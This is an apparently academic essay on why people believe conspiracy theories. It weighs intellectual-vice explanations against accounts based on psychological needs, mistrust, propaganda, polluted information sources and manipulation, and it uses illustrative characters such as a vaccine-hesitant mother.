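Douglas and colleagues conclude that conspiracy theories may be "more appealing than satisfying". In experiments, people who read persuasive cases for conspiracy theories about vaccines or climate change became more uncertain. Reading such theories also lowered people's sense of control and made them less willing to vote. In one exception, conspiracy theories protected people's satisfaction with their society after researchers had made its legitimacy seem doubtful.

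Most participants in these experiments were students or survey panel members, who did not believe the theories and were not especially threatened. A theory that unsettles a comfortable student might still console Dana, particularly if she meets a group of sympathetic parents through it. Douglas and colleagues call for studies of threatened people to test this.

If the theory comforts Dana, she has a reason to keep it. If it makes her feel more powerless, her need grows, and the theory may appeal to her even more. The needs account could therefore explain why she goes on believing whichever way those studies turn out, so her persistence alone cannot confirm it. Researchers would have to measure her needs and beliefs repeatedly to see which changed first.

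How far this account competes with the vice account depends on the need. Fear after a factory closure is a circumstance, so if it explains Dana's belief, her character explains less. But Douglas and colleagues also count defending one's beliefs against contrary evidence as an epistemic motive, which is close to dogmatism described without blame. Philosophers who locate vice in bad motives could accept this description and add that a person who wants reassurance more than truth is at fault. That judgment would be harsh for a frightened parent, but it may be fair for someone who is merely protecting an old opinion.

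### Narcissism and the wish to be unique

The motive account comes closest to the claim that believers are arrogant when it appeals to social needs. Psychologists use "narcissism" for an inflated view of oneself that depends on other people's admiration. Narcissists can blame a conspiracy for their failures instead of admitting fault. Tanesini similarly thinks that arrogant people rate their own intellects highly in order to feel good about themselves. If she is right, the need for self-esteem helps to cause arrogance, so the two explanations are compatible.

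Collective narcissism is the belief that one's group is great and that outsiders do not appreciate it enough. It correlated more strongly with conspiracy belief than individual narcissism did, but Biddlestone and colleagues cite an earlier review that found the strong link only for theories about other groups. A man who is modest about his own abilities may still resent how the world treats his country and believe that foreigners plotted against it. This fault differs from intellectual arrogance because he need not think his own judgement is better than an expert's.

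The evidence is weaker for the idea that believers enjoy having secret knowledge that sets them apart. Biddlestone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between conspiracy belief and a need for uniqueness, but there were signs that studies finding no link had gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.17, so it does not show that the link is zero. The wish to be special also fits badly with the finding that most believers think the majority agrees with them. Overconfidence is a further rival explanation, since it predicted belief independently of both narcissism and the wish to be special.

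### Mistrust first, misinformation second

The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre offers a different explanation, based on whom people trust. In *A Socio-Epistemic Model of Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, Pierre (2020) divides the path to belief into two parts. The first is epistemic mistrust, or mistrust of authoritative accounts, which ranges from ordinary scepticism, through suspicion of one institution, to rejecting every source of information. The second is biased handling of misinformation. People who no longer trust the usual authorities look elsewhere for answers, notice what fits their suspicions, and find conspiracy theories that others have already put together. Pierre thinks most believers do little theorising of their own.

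On this account, Dana lost trust in medicine when the hospital hid its mistake. After her son stopped talking, she discounted what her doctor told her and searched the internet, where she found websites that blame the vaccine. She might have believed something else if she had searched elsewhere.

Pierre argues that this is ordinary psychology, not illness. Most people in surveys believe at least one conspiracy theory, and everyone has the biases involved to some degree. Mistrust can also be justified. In one survey of 500 African Americans, nearly half believed that HIV was a man-made virus, and more than half believed that someone was withholding a cure for AIDS from the poor. Pierre connects such beliefs with racism and events such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The beliefs about HIV are false, but there is a good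 explanation for the mistrust behind them that does not involve bad character.

This is the strongest part of Pierre's case against blaming believers. His appeal to how common the biases are is weaker, because a fault can be widespread. Cassam, for example, doubts that gullibility is rare. Many philosophers would also call the second part of the model, searching only for what confirms one's suspicions, an intellectual vice. Pierre's account and the vice account therefore give competing explanations of why Dana stopped trusting doctors, but they largely describe the same conduct afterwards.

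The model also risks explaining too little. Pierre objects that it is circular to explain belief in one conspiracy theory by a general tendency to believe them, but explaining it by mistrust can be circular too. Anyone who thinks doctors are hiding the truth about vaccines necessarily mistrusts them on that subject. Mistrust explains the belief only if it came before the belief or extends beyond that subject, as Dana's did. Sometimes the mistrust comes second. Douglas and colleagues report experiments in which reading a conspiracy theory reduced trust in government institutions, even ones the theory did not mention. Pierre allows for this by treating mistrust and misinformation as reinforcing each other.

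Bowes and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between trust and conspiracy belief across 40 studies. That is stronger than the average for any of the three needs, though it accounts for only about 7% of the variation. They found no significant difference between kinds of trust, such as trust in government and trust in other people. This fits poorly with Pierre's view that mistrust is often specific to particular institutions. However, a fair test would match each kind of mistrust with theories about the same institution, since someone who mistrusts doctors may not believe that NASA faked the moon landing.

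### Trusting one's own eyes

Explanations based on needs or mistrust give little weight to what Dana saw. Munro calls believers who start from their own experience Rowbothians, after Samuel Rowbotham, a Victorian who told his readers to trust their senses about the shape of the Earth. Munro contrasts them with Esotericists, such as QAnon followers who decode hidden messages. Esotericists think they have special skills that most people lack, while Rowbothians think anyone could see what they have seen.

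Munro explains their stubbornness with the idea of epistemic territory, the subjects we assume one person knows better than another. People normally have authority on their own experiences and families. Correcting a stranger about what she had for dinner implies that she cannot be trusted on the simplest facts. Dana sees both her son's loss of speech and its cause as part of her territory, so when the doctor cuts her off, she feels that he is denying her basic competence.

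She decides that the doctor must be hiding something, though she could conclude that he is stupid or misinformed. She also begins to value being the kind of parent who trusts what she sees when officials tell her not to. Munro calls this an epistemic self-identity, a view of oneself based on the ways of forming beliefs that one values. Giving up the theory would then be harder for her than admitting a mistake about a vaccine, because she would also have to give up her idea of the sort of person she is.

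Dana knows when her son stopped talking, but she is mistaken in thinking she also knows why. The first signs of autism often appear at about the age when children get this vaccine, so some children will lose words soon after getting it even if it isn't the cause.

This resembles arrogance, since Dana puts her judgement above that of people who know much more about vaccines. But she does not claim to be cleverer than they are, and she is defending only a modest status, that of someone who can be believed about her own child. She has the concern with status that Callahan finds in arrogant people, but she may not have the inflated opinion of herself that Callahan's account also requires. She could still develop one. Munro observes that Rowbothians come to regard themselves as better thinkers than people who blindly trust the authorities. If Dana does the same, the doctor's rudeness might have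 helped to produce the arrogance that an observer later blames for her belief.

Munro excuses some of these believers but not others. His invented character Malika is a new mother with little access to medical information, whose doctor dismisses her concerns without offering another explanation. She may be reasoning well. Another character, Brian, believes the Earth is flat although he knows that scientists have studied the question, and he ignores the reading an astronomer suggests. Munro thinks Brian should at least suspend judgement, and that closed-mindedness is one possible reason he doesn't. Dana starts out like Malika but becomes more like Brian once someone tells her when the signs of autism usually appear.

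Munro admits that much of the evidence is anecdotal. The best of it comes from Canadians' letters about UFOs, which show that dismissive officials can lead people to infer a cover-up, but not how often this happens.

### What would change Dana's mind

If fear and powerlessness sustain Dana's belief, it should weaken once she finds a new job and her son begins to speak again. The closest available evidence suggests that belief does not change quickly. Albath et al. (2024) cite a study of conspiracy theories about Brexit in which people's answers nine days apart, on either side of the referendum, correlated at 0.78. In two other studies that questioned people four times, differences between people accounted for 75% to 80% of the variation in answers, and changes in each person's answers over time accounted for the rest.

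These figures do not refute the needs account. A correlation shows whether the strongest believers remained the strongest, so it would have been the same if everyone's belief had fallen by one point after the vote. Nine days is also a short time, and the losing side had new reasons to feel powerless. PsyPost's *Chronic unmet psychological needs are linked to stronger conspiracy beliefs* describes a study that followed people over several years and linked these beliefs to needs that remain unmet for a long time, which one new job might not satisfy.

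Suppose that Dana's fears remain, but the hospital admits what it did to her father and she finds a doctor who is honest with her. Pierre's model implies that she should start to listen, though the misinformation she has absorbed may slow her down. He cites a study of parents who had hesitated over vaccines and then changed their minds, most often because of information or assurances from a healthcare provider. But hesitant parents are easier to persuade than parents firmly opposed to vaccines, and the study does not show whether trust, the information or being heard persuaded them.

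Munro's account gives more weight to being heard. A doctor who accepted that the boy had stopped talking when Dana said he did, and then explained the timing, would not be asking her to doubt what she saw. Proof that nobody had conspired would probably achieve less. Munro thinks that Rowbothians are more committed to what they believe they saw than to the idea of a cover-up, so Dana might decide that the doctors were honest but foolish and still blame the vaccine.

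If a fault of character sustains her belief, a secure job, a doctor she trusted or a patient explanation should not matter much by itself, and she might stay convinced even after she had all three. This would not prove that she is dogmatic, because people can keep a belief out of habit, or to keep the friends who share it, long after its original cause has gone. It would help to know how she responds when a mechanic tells her she is wrong about the cause of a noise in her car. If she listens to him, her refusal to listen about vaccines probably has more to do with her son and her doctors than with a closed mind.

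## Political and social explanations: propaganda, partisanship and polluted sources

Dana found her theory on other people's websites. Her fears and mistrust of doctors help to explain why she went looking for an answer, but not why those websites existed or why they blamed the vaccine. Political and social explanations start with the people who supply conspiracy theories and the sources believers rely on.

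### Conspiracy theories as propaganda

In 2019 Cassam argued that conspiracy theories are a form of propaganda whose function is to promote a political agenda. His claim is about theories like the inside-job account of 9/11, which are speculative, contradict the received view and come mostly from amateurs. This is a narrower class than the minimal definition covers.

Cassam uses "function" to mean the purpose a theory serves, whatever its believers intend. According to one theory, the Obama administration staged the Sandy Hook school shooting to win support for gun control. This theory expresses the American alt-right's hostility to the federal government and opposition to gun control, and it gives people a reason to resist new gun laws. Sincere believers spread this message as effectively as people who don't believe the theory. Its main promoter, Alex Jones, who hosts the radio show InfoWars,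 admitted in court in 2022 that the shooting was "100% real".

Propaganda explains why a theory exists and why somebody circulates it, while the vice explanation concerns why a particular person accepts it and won't give it up. The two are compatible, since a propagandist would benefit from an audience of people like Oliver. But Cassam's political account also explains some individual beliefs without mentioning intellectual character. Hitler, for example, accepted the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* because he was already an anti-Semite. Cassam also cites 2014 research by Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent, which found that Americans who thought President Bush had ordered the 9/11 attacks tended to be liberals, while those who thought President Obama was born abroad tended to be conservatives. Arrogance cannot explain this pattern, because arrogant liberals and arrogant conservatives share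 the same vice but believe different theories. At most, it explains why they believe any such theory. Cassam admits that ideology doesn't explain why some people find an extreme ideology attractive.

Harris (2022), in *Conspiracy Theories, Populism, and Epistemic Autonomy*, accepts that people often use conspiracy theories as propaganda but denies that propaganda is their function. Theories that the Earth is flat, or that Paul McCartney died in the 1960s, have little to do with any political agenda. Many promoters want money. Jones sells food supplements and clothing, and some organisers of QAnon conferences have charged more than $500 a ticket. Harris argues that if promoters' intentions and a theory's effects determine its function, then making money is as much a function of conspiracy theories as politics is.

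Cassam replies that most well-known conspiracy theories are political and that the others can lead people to political ones. He counts the moon-landing theory as political because its believers accuse a hidden part of the government. He says the theory that Elvis Presley faked his own death barely counts as a conspiracy theory, because one person cannot conspire alone. That argument does not apply to the theory about McCartney, whose death other people would have had to conceal. And if a theory matters politically only because its believers may later adopt a different one, politics is a side effect of the first theory, not its function.

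Harris argues that conspiracy theories are also politically useful because accepting one means rejecting the experts who deny it. He imagines Alice, who comes to believe that vaccines cause autism and so stops trusting medical associations and major newspapers on some subjects. When they later condemn a fringe political movement, she gives their warning less weight, and she may warm to the movement if its leaders share her view of vaccines. The same process can begin with alternative medicine, which is not inherently propaganda.

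Harris also suggests that conspiracy theories appeal to people who feel that experts they have no connection to decide what counts as true. In a Dutch study of conspiracy culture, one participant objected to surrendering to doctors and said, "I want to stay in charge". Such people often follow new authorities, as QAnon's adherents follow its online interpreters, but they have chosen these authorities themselves. The desire to stay in charge resembles the entitlement that some philosophers find in arrogance. It can also come from a sense of exclusion, in which case the person may claim only an equal say, not superiority.

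People may also look for someone to justify what they already want to believe. *Where conspiracy theories come from, what they do* (Harris, 2024) discusses the idea of a "marketplace of rationalizations", in which people reward whoever supplies evidence for a belief they want to hold, perhaps because it flatters their group. They cannot believe something just because they want to, so the evidence has to look credible to them. On this account, Jones's listeners are partly responsible for what he tells them. A philosopher who locates vice in bad motives would find a vice here, whereas Porter, discussed below, describes listeners who want the truth and fall for a fraud.

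### Parties, losers and trends

If politics shapes which theories people believe, who believes them should change as parties win and lose elections. *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* (Levy, 2026) reports that political conspiracy theories are more widespread among supporters of the party that lost the last election, and that conspiracy thinking is more common among people who generally have little say in decisions. Uscinski and Parent write that "conspiracy theories are for losers", using "losers" only to mean people who have lost. Supporters do not become more dogmatic when their party loses an election, so character cannot explain this shift, though it might still explain which of the losing party's supporters believe the theories.

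*The future of conspiracy theory scholarship* (2025) notes that conspiracy belief is not confined to one political ideology or to the fringes of society, and that topics such as vaccination attract people on both left and right. Populism, which sets ordinary people against elites, is a better predictor, and Harris cites studies that found a strong correlation between populist attitudes and conspiracy belief. Part of this correlation comes from overlap in content, because a person who thinks the elite works against the people already accepts much of what many conspiracy theories allege.

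Some partisan answers are insincere. Levy describes an experiment in which researchers showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Trump's and Obama's first inaugurations and asked which was larger. Obama's was plainly larger, but a substantial minority of Trump voters chose Trump's. They were probably showing support for their side, which psychologists call expressive responding.

Levy's group asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from earlier research and one they had invented, in which the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who called the raccoon theory probably or definitely true also endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 among people who rejected it. Of those who endorsed the raccoon theory, 56% also said both that 5G networks spread the coronavirus and that the virus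 does not exist. Levy concludes that insincerity is a major source of the more bizarre answers. Some of these participants may instead have clicked "agree" without reading, but either way their answers are poor evidence that they believe the theories or that believers are gullible.

In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) tested whether conspiracy belief is growing, as many Americans think, by repeating 37 poll questions word for word. American pollsters had first asked these questions between 1966 and 2020. Belief had risen significantly for 6 of the theories, by 4 to 10 percentage points, and fallen for 15, by 3 to 31 points. The other 16 showed no significant change. On average, belief fell by 3.84 points.

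The same researchers tracked theories that people expected to be spreading. In March 2020, 31% of Americans thought powerful people had deliberately created and released the coronavirus, and in May 2021, 29% did. The share calling themselves QAnon believers was 5% in August 2019 and 6% in May 2021, though between 34% and 50% accepted related claims, such as those about a "deep state". In six European countries, 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018 showed one significant rise (Holocaust denial in Sweden, from 1% to 3%), seven significant falls and no significant change in the other 27.

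Pollsters tend to ask about a theory while it is in the news, so belief in it may fall later because people forget it. Uscinski and colleagues found that belief fell more when more time had passed between polls. But theories that pollsters first asked about recently did not start with more believers than older theories. People who distrust institutions may also have become less willing to answer surveys, which would hide a rise in belief. The researchers found no growth in a general measure of conspiracy thinking between 2012 and 2021, but the same unwillingness could have hidden a rise there too.

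These results count against the idea that social media has produced a new mass of believers. They do not settle whether vice or bad sources matter more, because both could have been common all along. The *Protocols*, for example, spread without the internet. Belief in a theory about the American hostages held in Iran during the 1980 election campaign fell by 31 points, which is too much for a change in the nation's character to explain, so publicity must matter a good deal to how many people believe a theory.

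The attitudes associated with conspiracy belief can also change while the overall level of belief stays the same. Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski (2024) found that the correlation between conspiracy thinking and support for political violence tripled between 2012 and 2022. The average American may be no more inclined to suspect a conspiracy than before, but those who are inclined to do so are now more likely to condone violence.

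### When officials spread the theory

Shields (2022), in *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories*, accepts for the sake of argument Cassam's distinction between ordinary theories about conspiracies and a defective class of conspiracy theories. Shields argues that powerful institutions produce the clearest and by far the most harmful examples of the defective class, whereas this literature typically portrays the conspiracy theorist as an outsider who distrusts the authorities.

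One candidate is the Bush administration's claim that Iraq was in league with al-Qaeda. American officials from both parties promoted claims like this, and also claimed that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Leading newspapers and foreign policy experts repeated these claims. Cassam calls the al-Qaeda claim an outrageous conspiracy theory on the first page of his 2019 book, but the book concentrates on theories about Sandy Hook, 9/11 and the Kennedy assassination.

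Shields's other main example comes from the Cold War. In 1947 FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told Congress that communism was like an epidemic and that the public should quarantine communists. In 1961, shortly after the failed invasion of Cuba, President Kennedy told the press that the country faced "a monolithic and ruthless conspiracy". The Soviet Union did have secret agents. But American officials treated communists everywhere as acting on Moscow's orders, even though their own intelligence analysts admitted they had no reliable inside information about the Kremlin's thinking.

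These claims would have counted as conspiracy theories on the minimal definition, but not on Harris's while the relevant experts endorsed them. Most people who believed them were deferring to officials and the press, so contempt for experts cannot explain their belief. If a vice was involved, it was probably the officials', such as the arrogance that Cassam finds in the planning of the Iraq war. These cases also give later sceptics a reason for distrust. Someone who believed the government about Iraq and then learned that it was wrong has evidence, which Oliver may lack, that officials can promote a false story with the press behind them.

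### Reasonable trust in polluted surroundings

Levy has made the most developed case that believers respond sensibly to bad surroundings. He sets it out in his 2021 book *Bad Beliefs* and restates it in a 2026 article. He calls a belief bad when it conflicts with a well-known expert consensus that rests on overwhelming evidence. He thinks such beliefs are mostly the result of people doing their best to find the truth in an intellectually polluted environment, where unreliable sources look like reliable ones, though he allows that irrationality and vice play some part.

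The argument starts from the fact that everyone depends on what other people tell them. Even a climate scientist knows only one part of the subject and trusts colleagues for the rest. A sensible person therefore looks for sources that seem competent and well disposed, and Levy cites research suggesting that even children do this. Political leaders who share a voter's values seem to be both. On this view, a Republican who doubts climate change because Republican leaders do is forming his belief in the same way as a Democrat who accepts it, but from different sources.

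Distrust can be reasonable for similar reasons. Even good governments weigh some people's interests more heavily than others', and people who notice that theirs count least have grounds to doubt official advice. Levy points out that distrust of health advice is highest in groups with the worst health, some of which have suffered neglect or unethical experiments.

Levy also argues that believers are not especially gullible. If they were, they should often fall for scams, but research suggests that scam victims tend to be emotionally vulnerable, a trait that does not seem to go with endorsing conspiracy theories. Cassam's account of Oliver needed this sort of evidence from other parts of life, but Levy's evidence counts against it. The evidence is indirect, because Levy compares two bodies of research and does not count how many believers have lost money to scams.

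The argument explains why people start to trust a source better than it explains why they continue. Levy says that relying on others is rational only while we stay alert to signs that they are unreliable. A listener who hears Jones admit that Sandy Hook was real and trusts him just as much the next day has missed such a sign. It is also doubtful that sharing a voter's values makes a politician competent on the climate. Levy treats political leaders as apparent experts on policy, but how fast the planet is warming is not a policy question.

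### Echo chambers and warnings in advance

Bad surroundings can also make a person discount the evidence that would correct him. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "echo chamber" for a group whose members learn to distrust outside sources, so that they discount the other side even when they hear it. Harris gives the example of Rush Limbaugh, an American radio host who told his large audience that government, academia, science and the media were the "four corners of deceit". A listener who accepted this would have few sources left that could correct Limbaugh.

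Another philosopher, Endre Begby, has studied a related technique called evidential preemption, in which a speaker warns followers in advance of what critics will say. Suppose a host tells his listeners that the newspapers will soon call him a liar because he is getting close to the truth. When they do, his listeners already have an explanation, and the criticism gives them little reason to doubt him, since they expected it whether or not he was lying.

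A host who warns listeners that newspapers will attack him may even gain their trust when the attack comes. Suppose a listener thinks the host is reliable with probability 0.6. She thinks a reliable host's prediction would come true with probability 0.95, and an unreliable host's with probability 0.7. By Bayes' theorem, once the newspapers attack him, her confidence should rise to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.28), or about 0.67. But she has misjudged how likely the prediction was to come true. Newspapers criticise unreliable hosts at least as often as reliable ones, so his correct prediction is no evidence that he is reliable.

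Honest speakers can use the technique too. A doctor may warn a cancer patient that some websites will tell her chemotherapy is a fraud, and she should remember the warning when she reads them. The value of such a warning depends on whether the speaker deserves trust, and a listener cannot learn that from the warning itself. A belief can therefore become self-sealing because of what a trusted speaker has said, even if the believer never set out to protect it.

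### How manipulators gain trust

Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, explains how people might come to trust such a speaker without being gullible. Porter attributes some false beliefs to vice, some to honest mistakes and some to manipulation, but focuses on manipulators, who mislead people for personal gain. The victims Porter describes are "competent" people, who need not reason especially well but have no flaws serious enough to count as vices.

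Porter draws on a 1995 review by Roger Mayer and colleagues, which found that people deciding whom to trust look for ability, benevolence and integrity. Porter's invented believer, Beth, trusts InfoWars. Its host first frightens listeners like her by persuading them that some danger would be risky to ignore. They now need someone to tell them about it, and he presents himself as devoted to the truth. They then look for evidence that he deserves their trust.

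Evidence of ability is easy to fake. In 2015 Jones claimed that the US government had used bombs to turn its own troops gay, and invited new listeners to search for "pentagon tested gay bomb". Those who did would find that the BBC and *The Guardian* had reported on a real proposal for such a weapon. Neither reported that anyone had built or used one, but a listener might remember only that a ridiculous story had turned out to be partly true. Levy recommends this kind of quick check against reliable sources, but here it could make a manipulator seem trustworthy.

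Other manipulators give people something to verify for themselves. The Flat Earth Society's forum presents a calculation that supposedly shows nobody could photograph Chicago from the Michigan shore if the Earth were round, followed by such a photograph. The calculation may be correct, but the conclusion ignores that air can bend light over the horizon. Credentials can mislead as well. Robert Malone has exaggerated his early work on mRNA vaccines by claiming to have invented the technology, while one web forum tells members that it isn't impressed by credentials.

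The host shows benevolence by flattering Beth as one of the few people who can see the truth and saying he is fighting to protect her. He shows integrity by sharing her moral and political commitments, as when Jones declares his love of the Second Amendment, and by telling emotional stories about what he has lost by being honest. By the end Beth has looked for and found the right kinds of evidence, but the host manufactured most of it.

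Porter counts people as competent only if their flaws fall short of vices, so the claim that manipulators can fool people without vices is partly true by definition. In the bomb example, Jones said that the government had used the bombs, and a careful reader of the BBC's report would notice that it did not confirm this. Porter is right that Beth has no vice if her failure to notice is a small, excusable lapse, but a critic might call her careless if she always makes this mistake. The example still makes the claim plausible, because almost anyone could make that mistake once.

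### Why Porter doubts fact-checking

Porter expects fact-checking to fail with people like Beth. Suppose InfoWars tells her that the organisers of the Grammy awards lied about Taylor Swift breaking records, and the BBC then reports that she did. Beth trusts InfoWars, so she takes the BBC's report as a sign that the BBC is unreliable. Someone who trusts the BBC would draw the same conclusion about a stranger whose Facebook post contradicted it. The correction therefore doesn't change Beth's belief, and she may trust the BBC less because of it.

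The reasoning is sound if Beth trusts InfoWars far more than the BBC. If she trusts them about equally, the contradiction should lower her confidence in both. The evidence Porter cites is also mixed. A 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that some corrections backfired and strengthened false beliefs. But in a 2017 study, participants, including Trump's supporters, believed his false statements less after researchers corrected them. A 2020 review found that corrections work less well when people find the source of the false claim credible. This supports Porter's view that fact-checks are weaker in such cases, but not the view that they do harm.

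Porter recommends undercutting Beth's trust in Jones rather than correcting his claim. Critics could challenge Jones's ability, but Beth has probably absorbed too much of his worldview for that to be easy. It may be simpler to show her that he doesn't care about his audience or live by his professed principles. If she stopped trusting him, she might look for better sources.

This remedy has the same problem as the one it replaces, because Beth must trust whoever tells her that Jones is a fraud. If the BBC says so, she can dismiss it, especially if Jones warned her that it would. Evidence from Jones himself would be harder to dismiss. He had promoted the Sandy Hook theory for years, so his admission in court was against his own interest. Beth can also watch a recording of it without having to trust a newspaper. She might still decide that he spoke under pressure, and if she abandons him, she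 may move to another host with the same methods.

### Different people in the same surroundings

Vice theorists can reply that many people hear Jones and do not believe him. Cassam makes a similar objection to psychologists who attribute conspiracy theories to universal biases, since a bias that everybody has cannot explain why only some people believe them. Explanations that appeal to polluted sources have the same problem when two people use the same sources and only one is convinced. If Beth's sister grew up in the same house and listened to the same programme but thought it was nonsense, the programme alone does not explain why Beth believes it.

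The difference need not be a vice, however. Beth may have lost a job when her sister didn't, or met a doctor like Dana's. Levy could add that two people who hear the same broadcast with different prior trust should respond differently, even if both reason perfectly. But Porter concedes that people who already have epistemic vices are probably easier to manipulate, and describes people who trust others before gathering much evidence as gullible in many cases. Some of Jones's listeners may therefore have epistemic vices and also be victims of manipulation.

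Surroundings can also create vices. Kidd (2021), in *From vice epistemology to critical character epistemology*, calls this "epistemic corruption", meaning damage to someone's intellectual character from prolonged exposure to conditions that encourage vice. Such conditions may give a person a new vice or activate a dormant one. They may also strengthen an existing vice, make it harder to get rid of, or spread it into more of the person's life. For example, someone who learns from a radio host to dismiss doctors might begin to dismiss mechanics and accountants too.

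Kidd lists several kinds of corrupting condition, and most of them fit the communities where conspiracy theories thrive. A community can lack people who show what careful inquiry looks like, or can give status to those who inquire badly. It can reward vice with attention and punish virtue, as when members of a forum abuse anybody who asks for better evidence. It can also present a vice as a virtue. A host who praises listeners for "thinking for themselves" whenever they ignore an expert makes it hard for them to notice that they are becoming closed-minded.

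Kidd also holds that people's social position affects which vices they are likely to develop. Those with many privileges may be more prone to arrogance, which fits Shields's examples of powerful officials better than it fits Dana. But Kidd offers a framework without measurements, so it remains unknown how often conspiracy communities corrupt their members. *Pathways to conspiracy*, the study of Reddit users described earlier, suggests that some apparent corruption is people choosing communities that suit them, although it did not measure their vices.

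If corruption is common, the two explanations describe different stages of the same process, in which bad sources lead to a vice that then keeps the belief in place. The accounts still differ on what should happen when the sources change. On Levy's view, a believer who gains good reason to trust better sources should gradually give up the theory. If his surroundings have made him dogmatic, he may hold on to it even after he has left them.

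### Evidence that would separate the two views

Comparing believers with other people at a single moment cannot settle whether sources or vices matter more, because people partly choose their sources. Suppose, using invented figures, that a survey finds 4% of careful thinkers and 6% of careless ones believe a programme's main theory if they never listen to it, compared with 25% and 35% of regular listeners. Belief is then 21 points higher among careful thinkers who listen and 29 points higher among careless ones, while carelessness is associated with a difference of only 2 points among non-listeners and 10 among listeners. The programme seems to matter more than carelessness, which matters mainly among listeners. But the survey cannot show how many careful thinkers tuned in because they already suspected a plot.

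An experiment could avoid that problem by choosing at random which people change their sources. Researchers would first measure participants' intellectual habits and their trust in institutions, then pay half of them to replace their usual programmes with reliable news for several months. If Levy is right, the paid participants' beliefs should shift as their trust does, and prior trust should be a better predictor of who changes than intellectual habits are. If intellectual vice keeps beliefs in place, the more dogmatic participants should change less than others who began with the same trust, and should return to their old programmes sooner once the payments stop.

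A smaller test would measure how quickly people stop trusting a source that becomes unreliable. Participants could take advice from an invented adviser on a subject they have no stake in, such as which of two unfamiliar plants grows faster. The adviser would be right at first and then begin to make obvious mistakes. If conspiracy believers stopped relying on him as quickly as everyone else, that would support Levy by showing that they respond normally to evidence about a source when politics and identity are not involved. If they were slower, and the slowest were also the hardest to persuade with good evidence against their theories, the vice explanation would gain the kind of support it now lacks.

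## Whether it is fair to accuse believers of vice

People usually call a conspiracy theorist gullible or closed-minded without experimental evidence. Kidd uses the term "vice-charging" for accusing someone of an epistemic vice. The charge can be wrong because the person does not have the vice, or because they have it but hold the belief for some other reason.

### What a fair charge requires

Kidd (2016) argues in *Vice Charging* that charges of vice, like charges of crime, should be precise. Accusers should define the vice and say whether they are accusing a person, a group or an institution. Members of a group differ, so "bankers are greedy" is unfair to bankers who merely went along with others. "Conspiracy theorists are arrogant" is just as unfair to somebody who heard a theory from a friend and never thought much about it.

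Accusers also need evidence of a stable pattern. Kidd points out that a person is dogmatic if he bluntly dismisses plausible claims consistently, on different occasions and without a good excuse, but not if he does so once on a bad day. An accuser can seldom know whether there is an excuse without hearing from the person, who may, for example, refuse to discuss vaccines because he spent all last week discussing them with his brother.

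A conspiracy belief by itself is poor evidence of vice. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 people are dogmatic, and that 15% of them believe a theory, compared with 10% of the other 800. Then 30 dogmatic people believe it, and so do 80 others. Anyone who called a believer dogmatic just for believing the theory would be wrong nearly three times out of four, even though dogmatic people are more likely to believe it.

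The evidence is better in *The Anatomy of Vice*, the opening chapter of Cassam's 2019 book, which draws on Thomas Ricks's account of the Iraq war. Senior officers told Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, that pacifying Iraq would take at least 300,000 troops. According to Ricks, Rumsfeld insisted on far fewer, put military dissent down to ignorance, and named the army chief's successor 14 months before the chief was due to retire. A general who had turned down the command in Iraq called Rumsfeld arrogant and said he didn't listen. This evidence covers several incidents and includes a witness's account, though Cassam does not vouch for Ricks's analysis and Rumsfeld might have told the story differently.

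### Parents who hesitated over the MMR vaccine

In *Misunderstanding vaccine hesitancy*, Cassam argues that accusing people of epistemic vice can itself be epistemically vicious. His example is the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). British health officials wanted 95% of children to have it, the level needed for herd immunity. After Wakefield's 1998 paper suggested a link with autism, uptake fell below 85% by 2002, and to 71% in some areas.

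Many of the parents who refused vaccines were educated and middle-class, so ignorance seemed a poor explanation, and some critics blamed gullibility and dogmatism instead. At a US congressional hearing, the mother of an autistic child said that parents like her had done thousands of hours of research and added, "We know what happened to our children." Michael Fitzpatrick, who wrote a book on the controversy, cited her as an example of the dogmatic outlook that selective reading can produce.

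Cassam relies on researchers who studied such parents closely. Melissa Leach and James Fairhead talked to parents in the places where they took their babies, and interviewed parents and health professionals. Jennifer Reich studied American parents who refused vaccines. The parents they describe had absorbed the common advice that a good parent is an expert on her own child. These parents asked how likely their child was to catch a disease and how badly it would affect him. Those in Reich's study who refused the MMR vaccine accepted the tetanus vaccine, because the danger of tetanus seemed much more compelling.

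Cassam argues that gullible people are too trusting, whereas parents who refused the MMR vaccine distrusted drug companies and official advice. Those who believed Wakefield showed poor judgement, which need not come from a general flaw of character. Others did not believe him but found the conflicting claims confusing and chose what looked like the cautious option.

The charge of dogmatism also fits many of them badly. Many of the parents Reich studied had no view about the MMR vaccine before they had children, so they had no belief then to be dogmatic about. Anne Rogers and David Pilgrim found that dissenting parents had generally begun by following medical advice. Cassam adds that parents who decided against the vaccine kept engaging with the official view because they were under pressure to justify themselves.

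This last point is weaker, since Cassam admits that parents may have engaged with the official view only to debunk it. A person can read every report in search of mistakes without taking any of them seriously, and Oliver could engage in that way too. The ethnographic evidence also consists largely of parents' own accounts of their thinking, and people tend to say they have weighed things up. Cassam replies that if these parents were not really making up their own minds, neither were the many who accepted the vaccine without question, and nobody accuses those parents of vice. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the fault lies in not thinking for oneself. But parents who accept the vaccine are trusting people who know more than they do, which is often sensible.

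Cassam also suggests that the parents may not have been mistaken about risk. They wanted to know whether the vaccine was safe for *their* child, and he doubts that population figures can settle this. But those figures do apply to a child whom nobody can tell apart from the rest. Suppose a vaccine harmed 10 children in a million, all because of a hidden weakness. A mother who cannot tell whether her son has the weakness should put his risk at 10 in a million, even though every child is unique. What she knows about him would matter if it included something linked to the harm. If 1,000 of the million children had a certain family history, and they included 5 of the 10 who were harmed, a child with that history would face a risk of 1 in 200.

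Cassam accepts that many hesitant parents overestimate their ability to understand the science, and that insisting on thinking for oneself can be disastrous without the necessary background knowledge. He concludes that vices may explain hesitancy in some cases, but that there is no good reason to think they do in most. He suspects that hesitant parents have no more epistemic vices than the average person.

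### How much of the case against Oliver survives

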